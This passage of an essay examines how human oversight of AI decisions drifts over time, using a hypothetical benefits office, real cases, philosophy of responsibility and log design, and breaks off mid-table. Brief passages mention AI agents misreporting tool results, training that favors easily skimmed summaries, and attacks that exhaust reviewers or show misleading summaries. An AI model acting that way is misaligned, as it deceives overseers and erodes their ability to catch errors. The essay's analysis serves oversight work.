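# Organizational mechanisms that make drift in human oversight of AI detectable and attributable

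## What oversight drift is and why it is hard to notice

Organizations that use AI systems for decisions about people, money or machinery usually assign someone to check the output before it takes effect. Oversight drift is a gradual, undecided decline in the quality of that checking. It is hard to notice because there is no signed decision, as there would be if a manager had adopted a policy of lighter review, and no single date when the checking failed. An organization can therefore lose much of the protection it counts on while its rules, job titles and approval forms stay the same.

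In a hypothetical public benefits office, an AI system reads each claim and recommends granting, reducing or refusing it, and a caseworker confirms or changes the recommendation. In the first month, the caseworkers open the income records, compare dates and sometimes phone the claimant. By the twelfth month, most of them read the summary line and click "confirm". The written procedure has not changed, no one has told them to skip the records, and every decision still carries a caseworker's name. Public agencies in Poland and Australia have come close to this situation.

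*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its operation or output creates a risk. "Deliberate" means that someone assigns the role and trains people for it. Oversight can still decline without anyone deciding to reduce it.

A reviewer checks an AI system's output or proposed action and can accept or reject it. In aviation, nuclear power and driving, this person is usually called an operator. A reviewer overrides the system by rejecting or changing its recommendation. The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers override, and the acceptance rate is the share they let stand. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that reviewers detect.

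Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) concludes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. A reviewer can have this bias on the first day of the job, so it is not the same as drift, which is a change over time. It is only one of the things that can contribute to drift.

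### Habit, lost skill and pressure from above

The most familiar cause is habit. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted output without evaluating it. One described checking the system's work at first and then leaving it to the system: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others checked less when they were in a hurry or the stakes seemed low. Attention can also fade within a single session, so that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as the hours pass.

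A reviewer may stay attentive and still lose the skill needed to judge the output. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from July 2026, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writes none. The lawyer may eventually stop noticing when a clause is missing. A caseworker who has not calculated an entitlement by hand for a year is in much the same position. Skill loss needs a different remedy from inattention, because a break restores attention but not lost skill.

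Organizational pressure can produce the same decline in people who are alert and competent. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Client advisors had the authority to override it. The EDPS describes heavy workloads, limited training and unclear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax data against the income welfare recipients had reported. Many employees processed debt notices without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

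Both cases are borderline under the definition. A manager who forbids overrides has made a decision, and calling the result drift would hide that. A manager who raises a quota has also made a decision, but may never have considered how the quota would affect checking. If an office cuts staff in March and its caseworkers have stopped opening income records by June, nobody decided to reduce checking, but one cause of the decline is a budget that someone signed.

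### Drift and justified trust

Fewer overrides can also be good news. If the vendor has corrected the benefits system's errors, caseworkers ought to intervene less. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations a month and caseworkers never override a correct one. Two very different histories then lead to the same override rate:

| | Wrong recommendations | Caught and overridden | Override rate | Catch rate | Errors let through |
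|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 100 | 80 | 8% | 80% | 20 |
| Twelfth month, better system | 25 | 20 | 2% | 80% | 5 |
| Twelfth month, weaker checking | 100 | 20 | 2% | 20% | 80 |

A supervisor who sees only the override rate cannot tell the second row from the third. In practice, both changes can also happen at once, with the system getting somewhat better and the caseworkers relaxing their checks by more than the improvement warrants. An organization may reasonably choose to check a better system less, but someone should make that choice openly and with evidence of the improvement.

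*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard the separation is with real data. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI coding agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. Between the early and late halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. With the reviews pooled by experience, the rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of a reviewer's work to 42.4% in the last, and inline comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which probably reflects waiting in a queue more than slow reading.

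Yu and colleagues weigh three explanations: growing trust justified by the evidence, a heavier workload, and habituation, in which repeated good experiences lead people to inspect less. They favor habituation under a growing workload, largely because comments fell as approvals rose. They reason that people whose trust had merely grown would have approved more but inspected just as closely.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because a comment usually records something a reviewer wants changed, so better code would draw fewer comments from an equally careful reader. Approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months. This counts against the idea that reviewers had become lenient about everything, but it fits improving agents just as well as it fits habituation. All four of the main agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge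 that they had no direct measure of the code's quality. They establish a change in behavior that somebody ought to investigate, but calling it drift would require knowing how many errors the reviewers missed.

### How small departures become the norm

Habit and pressure explain why one caseworker skips the income records on a busy afternoon, but not why a whole office regards skipping them as normal a year later. Sociologists of organizations have two explanations for that change.

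Diane Vaughan developed the first, normalization of deviance, in a 1996 study of the decisions to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Her publisher, the University of Chicago Press, summarizes it as a drift in which people slowly reclassify circumstances from "not okay" to "okay". *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws four mechanisms from this literature, and each has a counterpart in the benefits office. Production pressure comes from the backlog of claims, because careful caseworkers have to explain the delay. False assurance from prior success occurs when staff infer from a quiet month that their decisions were sound. Structural secrecy arises from the ordinary division of labor, because a team leader sees the number of closed claims, an appeals officer in another building sees the mistakes, and neither sees both. Erosion of independent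 oversight begins when the quality team grows friendly with the people it audits and starts to take their word.

This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. In Vaughan's account, competent people believe the practice is safe because each step differs so little from the one they accepted before. Patient Safety Learning's *Diane Vaughan's theory of the normalisation of deviance*, which applies the idea to healthcare, points out that outsiders may see the deviance at once while insiders do not. A survey asking the caseworkers whether they still check properly would therefore be a poor test of drift.

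The second account is organizational scholar Scott Snook's theory of practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook studied a 1994 incident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Each unit had adapted the rules to its daily work in ways that made sense locally. This was dangerous because each unit assumed that the others still followed the rules as written. The same can happen in the benefits office, where the caseworkers rely on the vendor to test the system and the vendor relies on the caseworkers to catch what its tests miss.

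Vaughan's concept concerns what a group comes to regard as acceptable, and Snook's concerns the gap between written procedure and actual practice. Neither would be visible in the office's manual. Barkett and colleagues describe such a gap at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant before its partial meltdown in 1979. Operators there handled routine anomalies informally because treating each one as a possible crisis would have been unworkable, and by the day of the accident their practice was far from the formal procedure.

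These are studies of disasters, though, and investigators look for departures from procedure after a disaster. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases establish how the dynamics operate, but not how often they end in failure. Many workarounds do no harm, and some work better than the written procedure. A gap between procedure and practice is therefore a reason to measure how well people are checking, but it doesn't prove that the checking has become worse.

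### Whether people miss gradual change

Both accounts assume that people notice a slow decline less readily than a sudden one. For years, the obvious experiment to cite for this was in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009). In the paper's first study, 76 participants looked at pictures of jars of pennies and approved or rejected someone else's estimate of the contents. To approve an estimate, a participant signed a statement that it was within 10% of the truth. Participants earned 4% of each estimate they approved, so inflated estimates paid more. However, one decision in ten was checked, with a $5 penalty for approving an estimate outside the 10% range.

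The jars always held about $10. For half of the participants, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. From the eleventh round on, everyone saw identical estimates. Participants who had seen the gradual increase approved 52% of these estimates, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump. In a second study, with 74 people, the approval rates were 43% and 12%.

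Max Bazerman, a co-author of the paper, no longer stands by its claims. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website that documents where the data in Francesca Gino's joint papers came from, that a direct replication he took part in had not confirmed the result. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies and that he had never had access to the raw data. Separately, a Harvard Business School investigation concluded that Gino had committed academic misconduct, according to The Harvard Crimson, and the university revoked her tenure in May 2025, as reported in GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025). Gino has sued Harvard. The failed replication counts against the finding whatever the outcome of that dispute, and the percentages should not be used as evidence in an argument about oversight.

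Related research does not fill the gap. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) links small transgressions to larger later ones, while Jacobs, in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, reports four experiments that count against this gradual escalation. Both papers study people's own dishonesty, not how closely they watch someone or something else.

A narrower finding, that people judge their own vigilance badly, offers better support. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a check fail visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, in some cases after running generic checks that could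 not have exposed the problem. Similarly, one interview participant recognized the lapse only when the AI cited an article that did not exist.

The experiment suggests why the people involved would not notice drift, though it cannot show drift because it does not track anyone over months. Many errors in a benefits office leave no obvious sign. A wrongly refused claim looks much like a rightly refused one in the file, and a claimant who gives up does not alert the office to the mistake.

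### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the work of overseeing itself causes the decline. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files or making payments, and ask a person for approval along the way. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Its repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", and the person stops looking closely at what they approve. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept the person skilled and aware of the situation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983, observing that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails.

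Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop, which remains a hypothesis. Developers often treat user approval as evidence of success when they train and evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads fluently, training can favor confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even harder.

Mitchell and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the effects will be modest and that users will learn when to trust an agent, as they learned to use search engines and autocomplete. First, a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorize while following a plan already under way. Second, there are already reports of lost attention and skill, along with a brain-activity study of people who wrote essays with a language model. Third, agents are changing too fast for people to catch up,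 and some improvements make errors harder to spot. Better reasoning, for example, can increase an agent's tendency to invent tools or misreport what tools returned.

The first answer is the best of the three. The second relies on self-reports and a study of writing rather than review, and neither compares how many errors a reviewer catches in the first month and in the twelfth. The third would be much weaker if newer agents made far fewer mistakes overall. The word "adapt" is also ambiguous. The interviewee who stopped checking once the system seemed to be doing well had adapted, and sensibly from their own point of view. Adaptation protects the claimant only if reviewers learn where the errors are, and to learn that, they need to be told about the errors they missed.

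An organization that wants to control drift therefore has to both detect the decline and attribute it. Detection requires a signal that does not depend on the reviewers' own sense of how carefully they work. Attribution means connecting the decline to a dated occasion when an identifiable person with authority and the relevant information acted or failed to act. Philosophers who use tracing, which grounds responsibility for a later failure in an earlier choice, need the same kind of occasion. For the benefits office, detection would mean learning in the fifth month that caseworkers now miss half of the wrong refusals, and attribution would mean knowing who received that figure, on what day, and what they did about it.

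## Why tracing responsibility needs an earlier decision

Suppose in the twelfth month a caseworker in the benefits office confirms a wrong refusal without opening the income records, and the claimant falls behind on the rent. The caseworker did not know the refusal was wrong and, after a year of clicking "confirm", did not notice skipping the records. An investigator who looked only at that moment would find it hard to say whether the caseworker was at fault. Philosophers often deal with such cases by looking for an earlier moment to which they can trace the responsibility, and they have argued at length about what must be true of that moment.

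### Control, knowledge and the drunk driver

Most theories of moral responsibility set two conditions. Under the control condition, people are responsible only for conduct they were able to govern, which excuses a man whose kleptomania gives him a literally irresistible desire to steal. Under the knowledge condition, also called the epistemic condition, they must have known what they were doing and what might come of it, or could reasonably have been expected to know. This excuses a friend who talks openly about a surprise party because nobody mentioned that it was a surprise. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) gives both examples.

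If the conditions applied only at the moment of harm, they would excuse too many people. Suppose a man gets drunk at a party, drives home and hits a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow to avoid the collision. He is still responsible, because he had control over whether to drink and knew, or should have known, how drinking affects driving. Tracing grounds responsibility for a later act or omission in an earlier one for which the person met both conditions. *More Trouble with Tracing* (Shabo, 2014) describes a driver whose iced tea someone has secretly spiked. The driver freely chose to drink the tea but could not have foreseen the effect, so there is no earlier choice to which blame can be traced.

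Tracing can make up for missing knowledge as well as missing control. In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Timpe mentions a student who does not know the answers on a test because he weighed studying against a fraternity party the night before and chose the party. The caseworker resembles the student more than the driver. In the twelfth month the caseworker can still open the income records but is unaware of having skipped them. Control is missing only where skill has been lost, as with someone who can no longer calculate an entitlement by hand.

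Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that people lose control of their conduct when they act without reflection. On the account they favor, people act freely when their conduct comes from a process of their own that is adequately sensitive to reasons, and a habit can be such a process. A caseworker who has confirmed claims by habit for a year would presumably still stop if the summary line gave the claimant's age as 190.

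### Jeff the Jerk

*The Trouble with Tracing* (Vargas, 2005) presents the best-known challenge to tracing. Jeff, a middle manager, has to tell a group of long-serving employees that they are losing their jobs, and he does it rudely and without feeling. Jeff is a jerk but doesn't reflect on it, and when people react badly to him, he blames their shortcomings. He became this way at 15, after concluding that only jerks attracted girls. He hesitated because he worried that his friends would make fun of him, but then he set about becoming a jerk and succeeded within a school year. He never imagined that he would one day dismiss employees in a despicable way, and nobody could reasonably have expected a 15-year-old to imagine it.

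Vargas expects readers to accept three things about Jeff. He is responsible for how he treated the employees. He lacked control at the time because his character had left him unable to respond to the reasons for treating them decently. And he could not reasonably have foreseen the outcome at any suitable earlier time. These cannot all be true if responsibility requires an outcome to be reasonably foreseeable at some suitable earlier time. Vargas concludes that philosophers must give up tracing, revise the knowledge condition or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

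Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff lacks control, since we normally assume that even a thorough jerk can act better. Their main reply, however, is that Jeff only needed to foresee the outcome in general terms to be responsible for it. At 15, he could have foreseen that the character he was acquiring would lead him to treat some people poorly at some point, even though he could not have foreseen dismissing these particular employees and probably could not have foreseen dismissing anyone. Similarly, a drunk driver can be responsible for hitting a pedestrian without having foreseen which one he would hit. Thinking of himself as becoming "cool" would not excuse Jeff, because being cool in that way still involved treating people badly.

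The reply works well for a reviewer who makes a choice. Suppose that in March, to clear a backlog, a caseworker decides to stop opening the income records for small claims. In November, a wrong refusal of a small claim gets through. The caseworker could not have foreseen this claimant or this error, but could easily have foreseen that some small claims would go wrong without a check. As Shabo reads the reply, the caseworker is to blame for this claimant's loss in particular, because it is the kind of event the caseworker could have foreseen.

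There must be some limit to how coarse the description can be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* raises the question of whether foreseeing "causing something bad" would be enough. If it were, any shortcut at work would make a person answerable for almost everything that followed. "Something may go wrong in this office" seems too vague, but "Some wrong refusals will get through because I did not read the records" seems specific enough, since it names a kind of harm and how it comes about.

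### A slow change with no turning point

Drift involves no decision that can be dated, so the caseworker who made a choice in March is not an example of it. Shabo objects on similar grounds to Fischer and Tognazzini's reply, which depends on Jeff having decided to become a certain way. Shabo invents Greg the Greedy, who never makes such a decision. Greg arrives at a new school in seventh grade and gradually picks up the smug manners of the dominant students. He later drops the manners but still divides the world into people who matter and people who don't. As an adult, he has to write a report recommending layoffs, and he searches for every possible cut in the hope of a slightly larger bonus. By then he cannot recognize the interests of people he considers beneath him as a reason to hold back.

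Shabo goes through twelve moments in Greg's history, from his first imitation of a classmate to his first real job, and finds none at which Greg should have seen that he risked causing serious hardship through indifference. Shabo still thinks Greg is to blame, because at each stage he knew in a general way how he was treating people and ignored reasons to change, which made him less receptive to the next warning. The blame passes from stage to stage, although no single stage could account for it alone. Shabo calls this an "untraceable responsibility transmission".

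Shabo tentatively proposes a compromise in which responsibility for an outcome requires foreseeability only if there was a pivotal time, a moment when an act carried a recognizable risk of removing any reasonable opportunity to avoid the outcome later. Starting to drink with no plan for getting home is such an act, but nothing Greg did at school was. If there was no pivotal time, it can be enough that the person had some awareness of the developing fault and could see a reason to change course.

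The caseworker may not meet even this weaker requirement. Greg could see that his classmates disliked his remarks, but a caseworker who skips a check usually gets no reaction. In the first month described earlier, 100 of the system's 1,000 recommendations were wrong, and caseworkers caught 80 of them. At those rates, skipping the records on one randomly chosen file has a 92% chance of making no difference. Skipping them on 1,000 files lets through about 80 errors that a check would have caught, but caseworkers decide whether to check one file at a time, and they rarely find out which omissions did harm.

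A caseworker probably has the awareness that Shabo requires if they sometimes think "I used to read these", and probably lacks it if they never do. People are poor judges of their own vigilance, as the programmers showed when they confidently missed silent defects.

Staff turnover in an office adds a complication that Greg's story does not have. A caseworker who joins in the tenth month and learns from colleagues that confirming a claim means reading the summary line has never drifted. Shabo's transmissions run through one person's history, but here one person made the early omissions and another made the late ones.

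Vargas's other examples suggest looking elsewhere for the source of responsibility. Ruben comes home from a football game after a few beers, throws his small niece into the air as he always does, and drops her. Fischer and Tognazzini trace his responsibility to the throw, since he knew when he took up the habit that it was risky. Paulina, on a first visit to Florida, freezes in terror while an alligator attacks her son. Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that she is responsible, but if she is, they would trace it to her failure to find out beforehand what animals live there. An office can fail to inquire in the same way, by never asking how many errors its caseworkers miss.

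### Responsibility for what nobody noticed

An unwitting omission occurs when someone fails to do something they should have done and doesn't realize it. *Habit, Omission and Responsibility* (Douskos, 2020) argues that unwitting omissions and habitual acts raise the same problem, because both challenge the assumption that responsibility requires awareness. The caseworker's conduct involves both a habitual click and an unnoticed failure to read. Philosophers have proposed several ways to handle this problem, and they disagree about how much must have happened earlier for the person to be responsible.

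Holly Smith's answer, from 1983, is the benighting act, an earlier culpable act, such as failing to inform oneself, that leaves a person ignorant later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pilot who takes off without noticing an engaged gust lock, which holds an aircraft's control surfaces still on the ground. If the pilot skipped part of the preflight checklist, that omission is the benighting act, and the pilot's blame for taking off traces back to it. In the benefits office, the benighting act might be a manager's decision to cancel a monthly check on closed claims. According to Clarke's *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission*, Smith requires that the person actually foresaw the risk of later wrongdoing, so cancelling the check without thinking about errors would not count.

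That requirement leads to a regress, because benighting acts are often unwitting too. Gideon Rosen's example is a surgeon who orders type B blood for a type A patient because she neglected to double-check the chart. On the reconstruction in Rudy's *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, she is to blame for the transfusion only if she is to blame for not knowing the blood type, and she is to blame for that only if she is to blame for not checking the chart. She most likely forgot to check it, so we then have to ask why she forgot and whether she should have asked a colleague to remind her. The regress stops only at a moment when she knowingly did what she believed she ought not to do, which philosophers call akrasia.

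Rosen concludes that we are rarely, if ever, justified in judging that someone is blameworthy. Akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment, is hard to identify even in oneself, since people who start out believing that something is wrong often persuade themselves otherwise just before they do it. Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy, who defend similar arguments, think it is rare for people to knowingly keep themselves ignorant.

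Clarke sees such a sweeping conclusion as a reason to doubt the premises. Still, the argument fits oversight uncomfortably well, because few people in the benefits office ever think "I ought to check this, and I won't." But Rosen's skepticism is partly about evidence, and an organization has some influence over what evidence exists. If a manager writes "we will miss more errors this way, but clear the backlog", an investigator has much better evidence than a memory of the manager's mood. The message would not fully satisfy Rosen, since it doesn't prove what the manager believed at the time of acting.

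Nelkin and Rickless (2017) propose a less demanding kind of tracing in *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions*. On their view, people who leave a dog in a hot car or forget a promised errand are responsible if they had an earlier opportunity to avoid the omission. Having that opportunity requires a general awareness of the risk but no decision. Suppose a trainer tells caseworkers in January that attention fades when nearly every recommendation is right, and that they can ask for a second reader. A caseworker who lets the opportunity pass could then be responsible for a missed error in November without having decided anything in between. This view fits drift much better than one that requires a choice. But nearly everyone knows that people get careless, so if such general awareness were enough, the view would excuse almost no one.

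Other philosophers think blame does not require an earlier event. George Sher, Clarke and Rudy defend different versions of the capacity view, on which a person can be directly to blame for failing to notice something they should have noticed and were able to. In Clarke's example, he promises his wife as he leaves the office that he will stop at the store for milk, then drives past it while thinking about a paper. It was reasonable to trust his memory, so he was not at fault earlier, yet he accepts that she has some grounds for blame. On Clarke's account, the omission is blameworthy if he was free to act and his lapse fell below a standard set by his own mental abilities and his situation.

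Rudy applies a similar test to the surgeon. The surgeon had the ability to remember the chart and a fair opportunity to use it, so she is to blame for forgetting, and the search for an earlier cause ends there. Rudy would assume that an adult who seems normal has such abilities unless there is evidence otherwise, such as a neurological disease, a history of nearly always forgetting the chart, or exhaustion in a third consecutive 12-hour shift.

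This is persuasive for a single lapse, but over a year of drift a person's own standard changes. In the second month, a caseworker who nearly always reads the records falls below their own standard by skipping one. By the twelfth month, they have skipped hundreds and lost some of the skill they would need to spot an error. That history is now evidence that they can no longer do the job, so the case for blaming them directly weakens as they drift further. Rudy notes that a surgeon who often forgets might have a further duty to ask colleagues for reminders. The caseworker's equivalent duty would have arisen months earlier, so tracing responsibility again requires finding an earlier moment. If exhaustion explains the drift, responsibility may lie with whoever set the shifts.

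Levy has a different objection to capacity views. He argues that people who do not realize their attention has wandered could bring it back only by luck, and that it is unreasonable to demand this of them. In 2019 Rudy, publishing as Fernando Rudy-Hiller, accepted part of this worry and added the requirement that people be aware of the risk of a lapse and know how to prevent it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether the revised view is a tracing view after all. It is at least close to Nelkin and Rickless's view, and on both views it matters a great deal whether anyone had told the caseworkers about the risk.

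Matt King and Andrew Khoury deny that a theory of responsibility needs tracing. Flummer (2016), in *In Defense of Tracing*, summarizes and rejects their arguments. King holds that recklessness or negligence fully explains the drunk driver's responsibility. Khoury holds that people are never responsible for the consequences of their actions. As Shabo describes this view, consequences matter only as evidence of the attitude with which someone acted, so a person who takes a risk is equally blameworthy whether or not they get lucky. Shabo objects that the view leaves out later decisions that also need explaining, such as a drunk person's decision to drive.

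This dispute matters less to an investigator than one might expect. If King is right, the investigator still has to find the reckless or negligent act, which someone committed on a particular day, knowing only some of the facts. Khoury's view would change what the investigator does next. On that view, a manager who ignored a warning about missed errors would deserve the same blame whether or not any claimant later lost money.

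### Understanding the system in advance

The arguments so far concern one person's history, but the benefits office has caseworkers, managers, a vendor and a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) extend tracing to such arrangements in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They developed their account for autonomous weapons but intend it to apply more widely. On their account, a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the relevant human reasons (the tracking condition) and also meets a tracing condition.

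The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, operates or deploys the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how the condition fails when different people meet these two requirements. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets both requirements, which leaves a responsibility gap.

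Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, give a civilian version in which a carmaker knows the limits of its automated driving system but uses the terms and conditions to pass responsibility to drivers, who overestimate what the car can do. The benefits office would have the same gap if the vendor knew its system misread irregular earnings, the contract made the office responsible for every decision, and the caseworkers did not know about the problem.

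Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe a duty that applies before the work begins. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that can steer them away from other aircraft. Pilots normally defer to it but can override it. A pilot is supposed to check in advance, or have someone else check, that the cockpit will allow them to do what they should. If they could have checked but didn't, and the system later prevents them from avoiding a collision, their responsibility traces back to the missing check. Designers have a matching duty not to make the check impossible or unduly difficult. If the pilot could not have discovered the problem, the responsibility may lie with the designers or with others further up the chain.

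The same check in the benefits office could be done with arithmetic. If the quota allows four minutes for each claim and the income records take ten minutes to read, caseworkers cannot both read the records and meet the quota. Anyone could have worked this out before the first claim arrived. It seems unfair to place the whole duty to check on caseworkers, though, because a caseworker can rarely refuse a quota, unlike a pilot, who can refuse to fly. The person who sets the quota is better placed to check.

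The tracing condition requires a person who understands the system but, unlike tracing in the drunk driver's case, it does not require a past choice. An official could understand the software well, accept responsibility for it and make no decision about it all year while the caseworkers gradually stopped reading. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a system as including its human operators, so an official who knew the software but not the state of the checking would understand only part of the system. They also want the condition to ensure that there are people able and motivated to prevent an accident, as well as someone to blame after one. Those people need to learn of the decline in checking while they can still act.

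### What a decision point must contain

Drift tends to leave no moment that meets the conditions for tracing responsibility, so an organization that wants one has to create it. Attribution depends on such a decision point, which requires a date, a person, authority to act and evidence available at the time.

The date matters because the knowledge condition concerns what someone could foresee at a particular time. Without a date, it is easy to credit people with knowledge they gained only after the harm. The person has to be an individual, because "the department was aware of the issue" does not show whether anyone in it was both informed and able to respond. That person also needs authority to meet the control condition. A caseworker who warns that the quota leaves no time to read the records, but cannot change it, has done roughly what anyone could ask. The decision point comes when the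 warning reaches someone who can lower the quota, add staff or suspend the system.

Evidence is the most disputed of the four, because philosophers disagree about whether a person must have foreseen the harm or only been able to foresee it. Fischer and Tognazzini require only that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Daniel Miller's objection that someone can be blameless for failing to foresee what was foreseeable, and that if blameless ignorance excuses an action, it should excuse the consequences too. An organization doesn't have to settle this argument, because proof that a manager opened a report and replied to it will support a judgment of responsibility under more theories than proof that the report was in a shared folder.

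Suppose that on May 3 the head of claims, who sets the quota, reads that caseworkers now miss half of the wrong refusals, up from a fifth in January, but changes nothing. In late May, a caseworker confirms a wrong refusal without opening the records. The head could not have foreseen that this particular claimant would be affected, but could foresee that more people would wrongly lose benefits, and had the power to act. Leaving the quota alone counts as much as signing a new one would have. May 3 may not be a pivotal time in Shabo's strict sense, because the head could still act in June, although that would be too late for a claimant whose case closed in May.

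The head of claims may still have made a defensible choice. Slower checking might have left hundreds of people waiting for money they urgently needed, and the head may have weighed that against the errors. This example doesn't show whether real records contain enough to judge such a choice, or what the law requires of the people who make it. But the investigator can now ask the head of claims to explain a particular decision, which is fairer than asking a caseworker why, after a year of summaries that looked correct, they didn't notice they had stopped reading.

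## Logging overrides, acceptances and review time

Caseworkers at the benefits office confirm or change every recommendation in software that can record each decision as they make it. These records give the office evidence that does not depend on how careful the caseworkers feel they are being. Whether the records reveal drift depends on what each entry contains and what the office calculates from them.

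### What one entry contains

Suppose a caseworker confirms a wrong refusal in October, and the claimant appeals. The log might hold this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Claim 20417: two employers, irregular hours |
| System version | 3.2, in use since September 1 |
| Recommendation | Refuse: earnings above the limit |
| Reviewer | Caseworker 17 |
| Time open | 42 seconds, from 10:42:05 to 10:42:47 |
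| Evidence consulted | Summary page only |
| Decision | Confirmed |
| Reason | Blank |

The case number links the entry to the appeal, and the note about employers and hours lets the office compare this decision with others of similar difficulty. The version number matters because a vendor can change the system's error rate overnight. If overrides drop on the day version 3.2 arrives, the new version is the most likely cause, but if they decline for months under a single version, the cause is probably a change in the caseworkers or the claims.

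The office should store the recommendation in the exact words the caseworker saw on screen, because a misleading summary can deceive even a careful reader. The Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), cites work by Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate deliberate attacks of this kind. An attacker could wear reviewers out with requests for approval or show them harmless-looking summaries.

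Review time should be counted from when the caseworker opens the claim, to exclude time in the queue, which Yu and colleagues could not separate from reading time. The list of evidence consulted does not prove that anyone read the records they opened, but a caseworker who never opened the income records almost certainly did not check them.

The decision field needs more than two values, because an office that records edits as approvals will understate its override rate. Bengio and colleagues describe LangChain, a software framework that lets a person approve, edit or reject each action an AI agent proposes.

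Even a complete log entry identifies only who clicked. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organizational chart as proof of oversight. It calls instead for a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, the trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The October entry includes the reviewer's name but not their authority or why 42 seconds seemed like enough.

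The office therefore needs a second, much shorter log of changes to the conditions of review, such as quotas, staffing and screen layout, that records the date of each change and who approved it. If the head of claims cut the time target from ten minutes to four on March 4, that entry may be more useful for explaining later drift than the thousands of caseworker entries that follow it.

### The price of an override

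The last field in the October entry is blank because the office, like many, asks for a reason only when a caseworker disagrees with the system. Disagreement is unusual and someone may want to learn from it, but asking for a reason only then makes disagreeing slower than agreeing. If a written reason takes six minutes and confirming takes one click, explaining 79 overrides a month takes almost eight hours of staff time. A caseworker who is unsure about a claim and behind on the quota can save six minutes by agreeing.

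Requiring a written reason also discourages overrides because it gives supervisors something to criticize, whereas a confirmation needs no explanation. Polish client advisors whose managers feared scrutiny from above would have felt this exposure whether or not they had to fill in a form.

Requiring reasons only for overrides also leaves the office without the information it most needs. When a reviewer misses an error, the case is logged as an acceptance, so the log contains no reason for the decision.

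Requiring a full explanation for every decision would remove the imbalance, but at 1,000 claims a month caseworkers would mostly write "agree with system". It would be less work to require one short entry for both confirmations and overrides, preferably a fact that caseworkers can find only by opening the record because it isn't on the summary page, such as last month's earnings from the second employer. The office could also ask for longer reasons on a random sample of both kinds of decision, so that neither choice predictably brings more paperwork.

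### Why the override rate cannot reveal drift

The simplest number to compute from the log is the override rate, and managers tend to watch it for that reason. An earlier example assumed that caseworkers never override a correct recommendation. In practice they sometimes do, so the rate has two parts. Let *p* be the share of the AI system's recommendations that are wrong, *d* the catch rate, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly override. Then:

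override rate = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose that 10% of recommendations are wrong, and that caseworkers override 70% of the wrong recommendations and 1% of the correct ones. The override rate is then 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 7.9%. The first term is the share of all recommendations that caseworkers rightly override, and the second is the share they wrongly override.

As in the earlier example, either a better system or worse reviewing could lower the rate, here to about 2.4%. The system's error rate could drop to 2%, or the catch rate could collapse to 15%, with everything else unchanged. Per 1,000 recommendations, rounded to whole cases:

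| | Errors | Caught | Correct ones overridden | Total overrides | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
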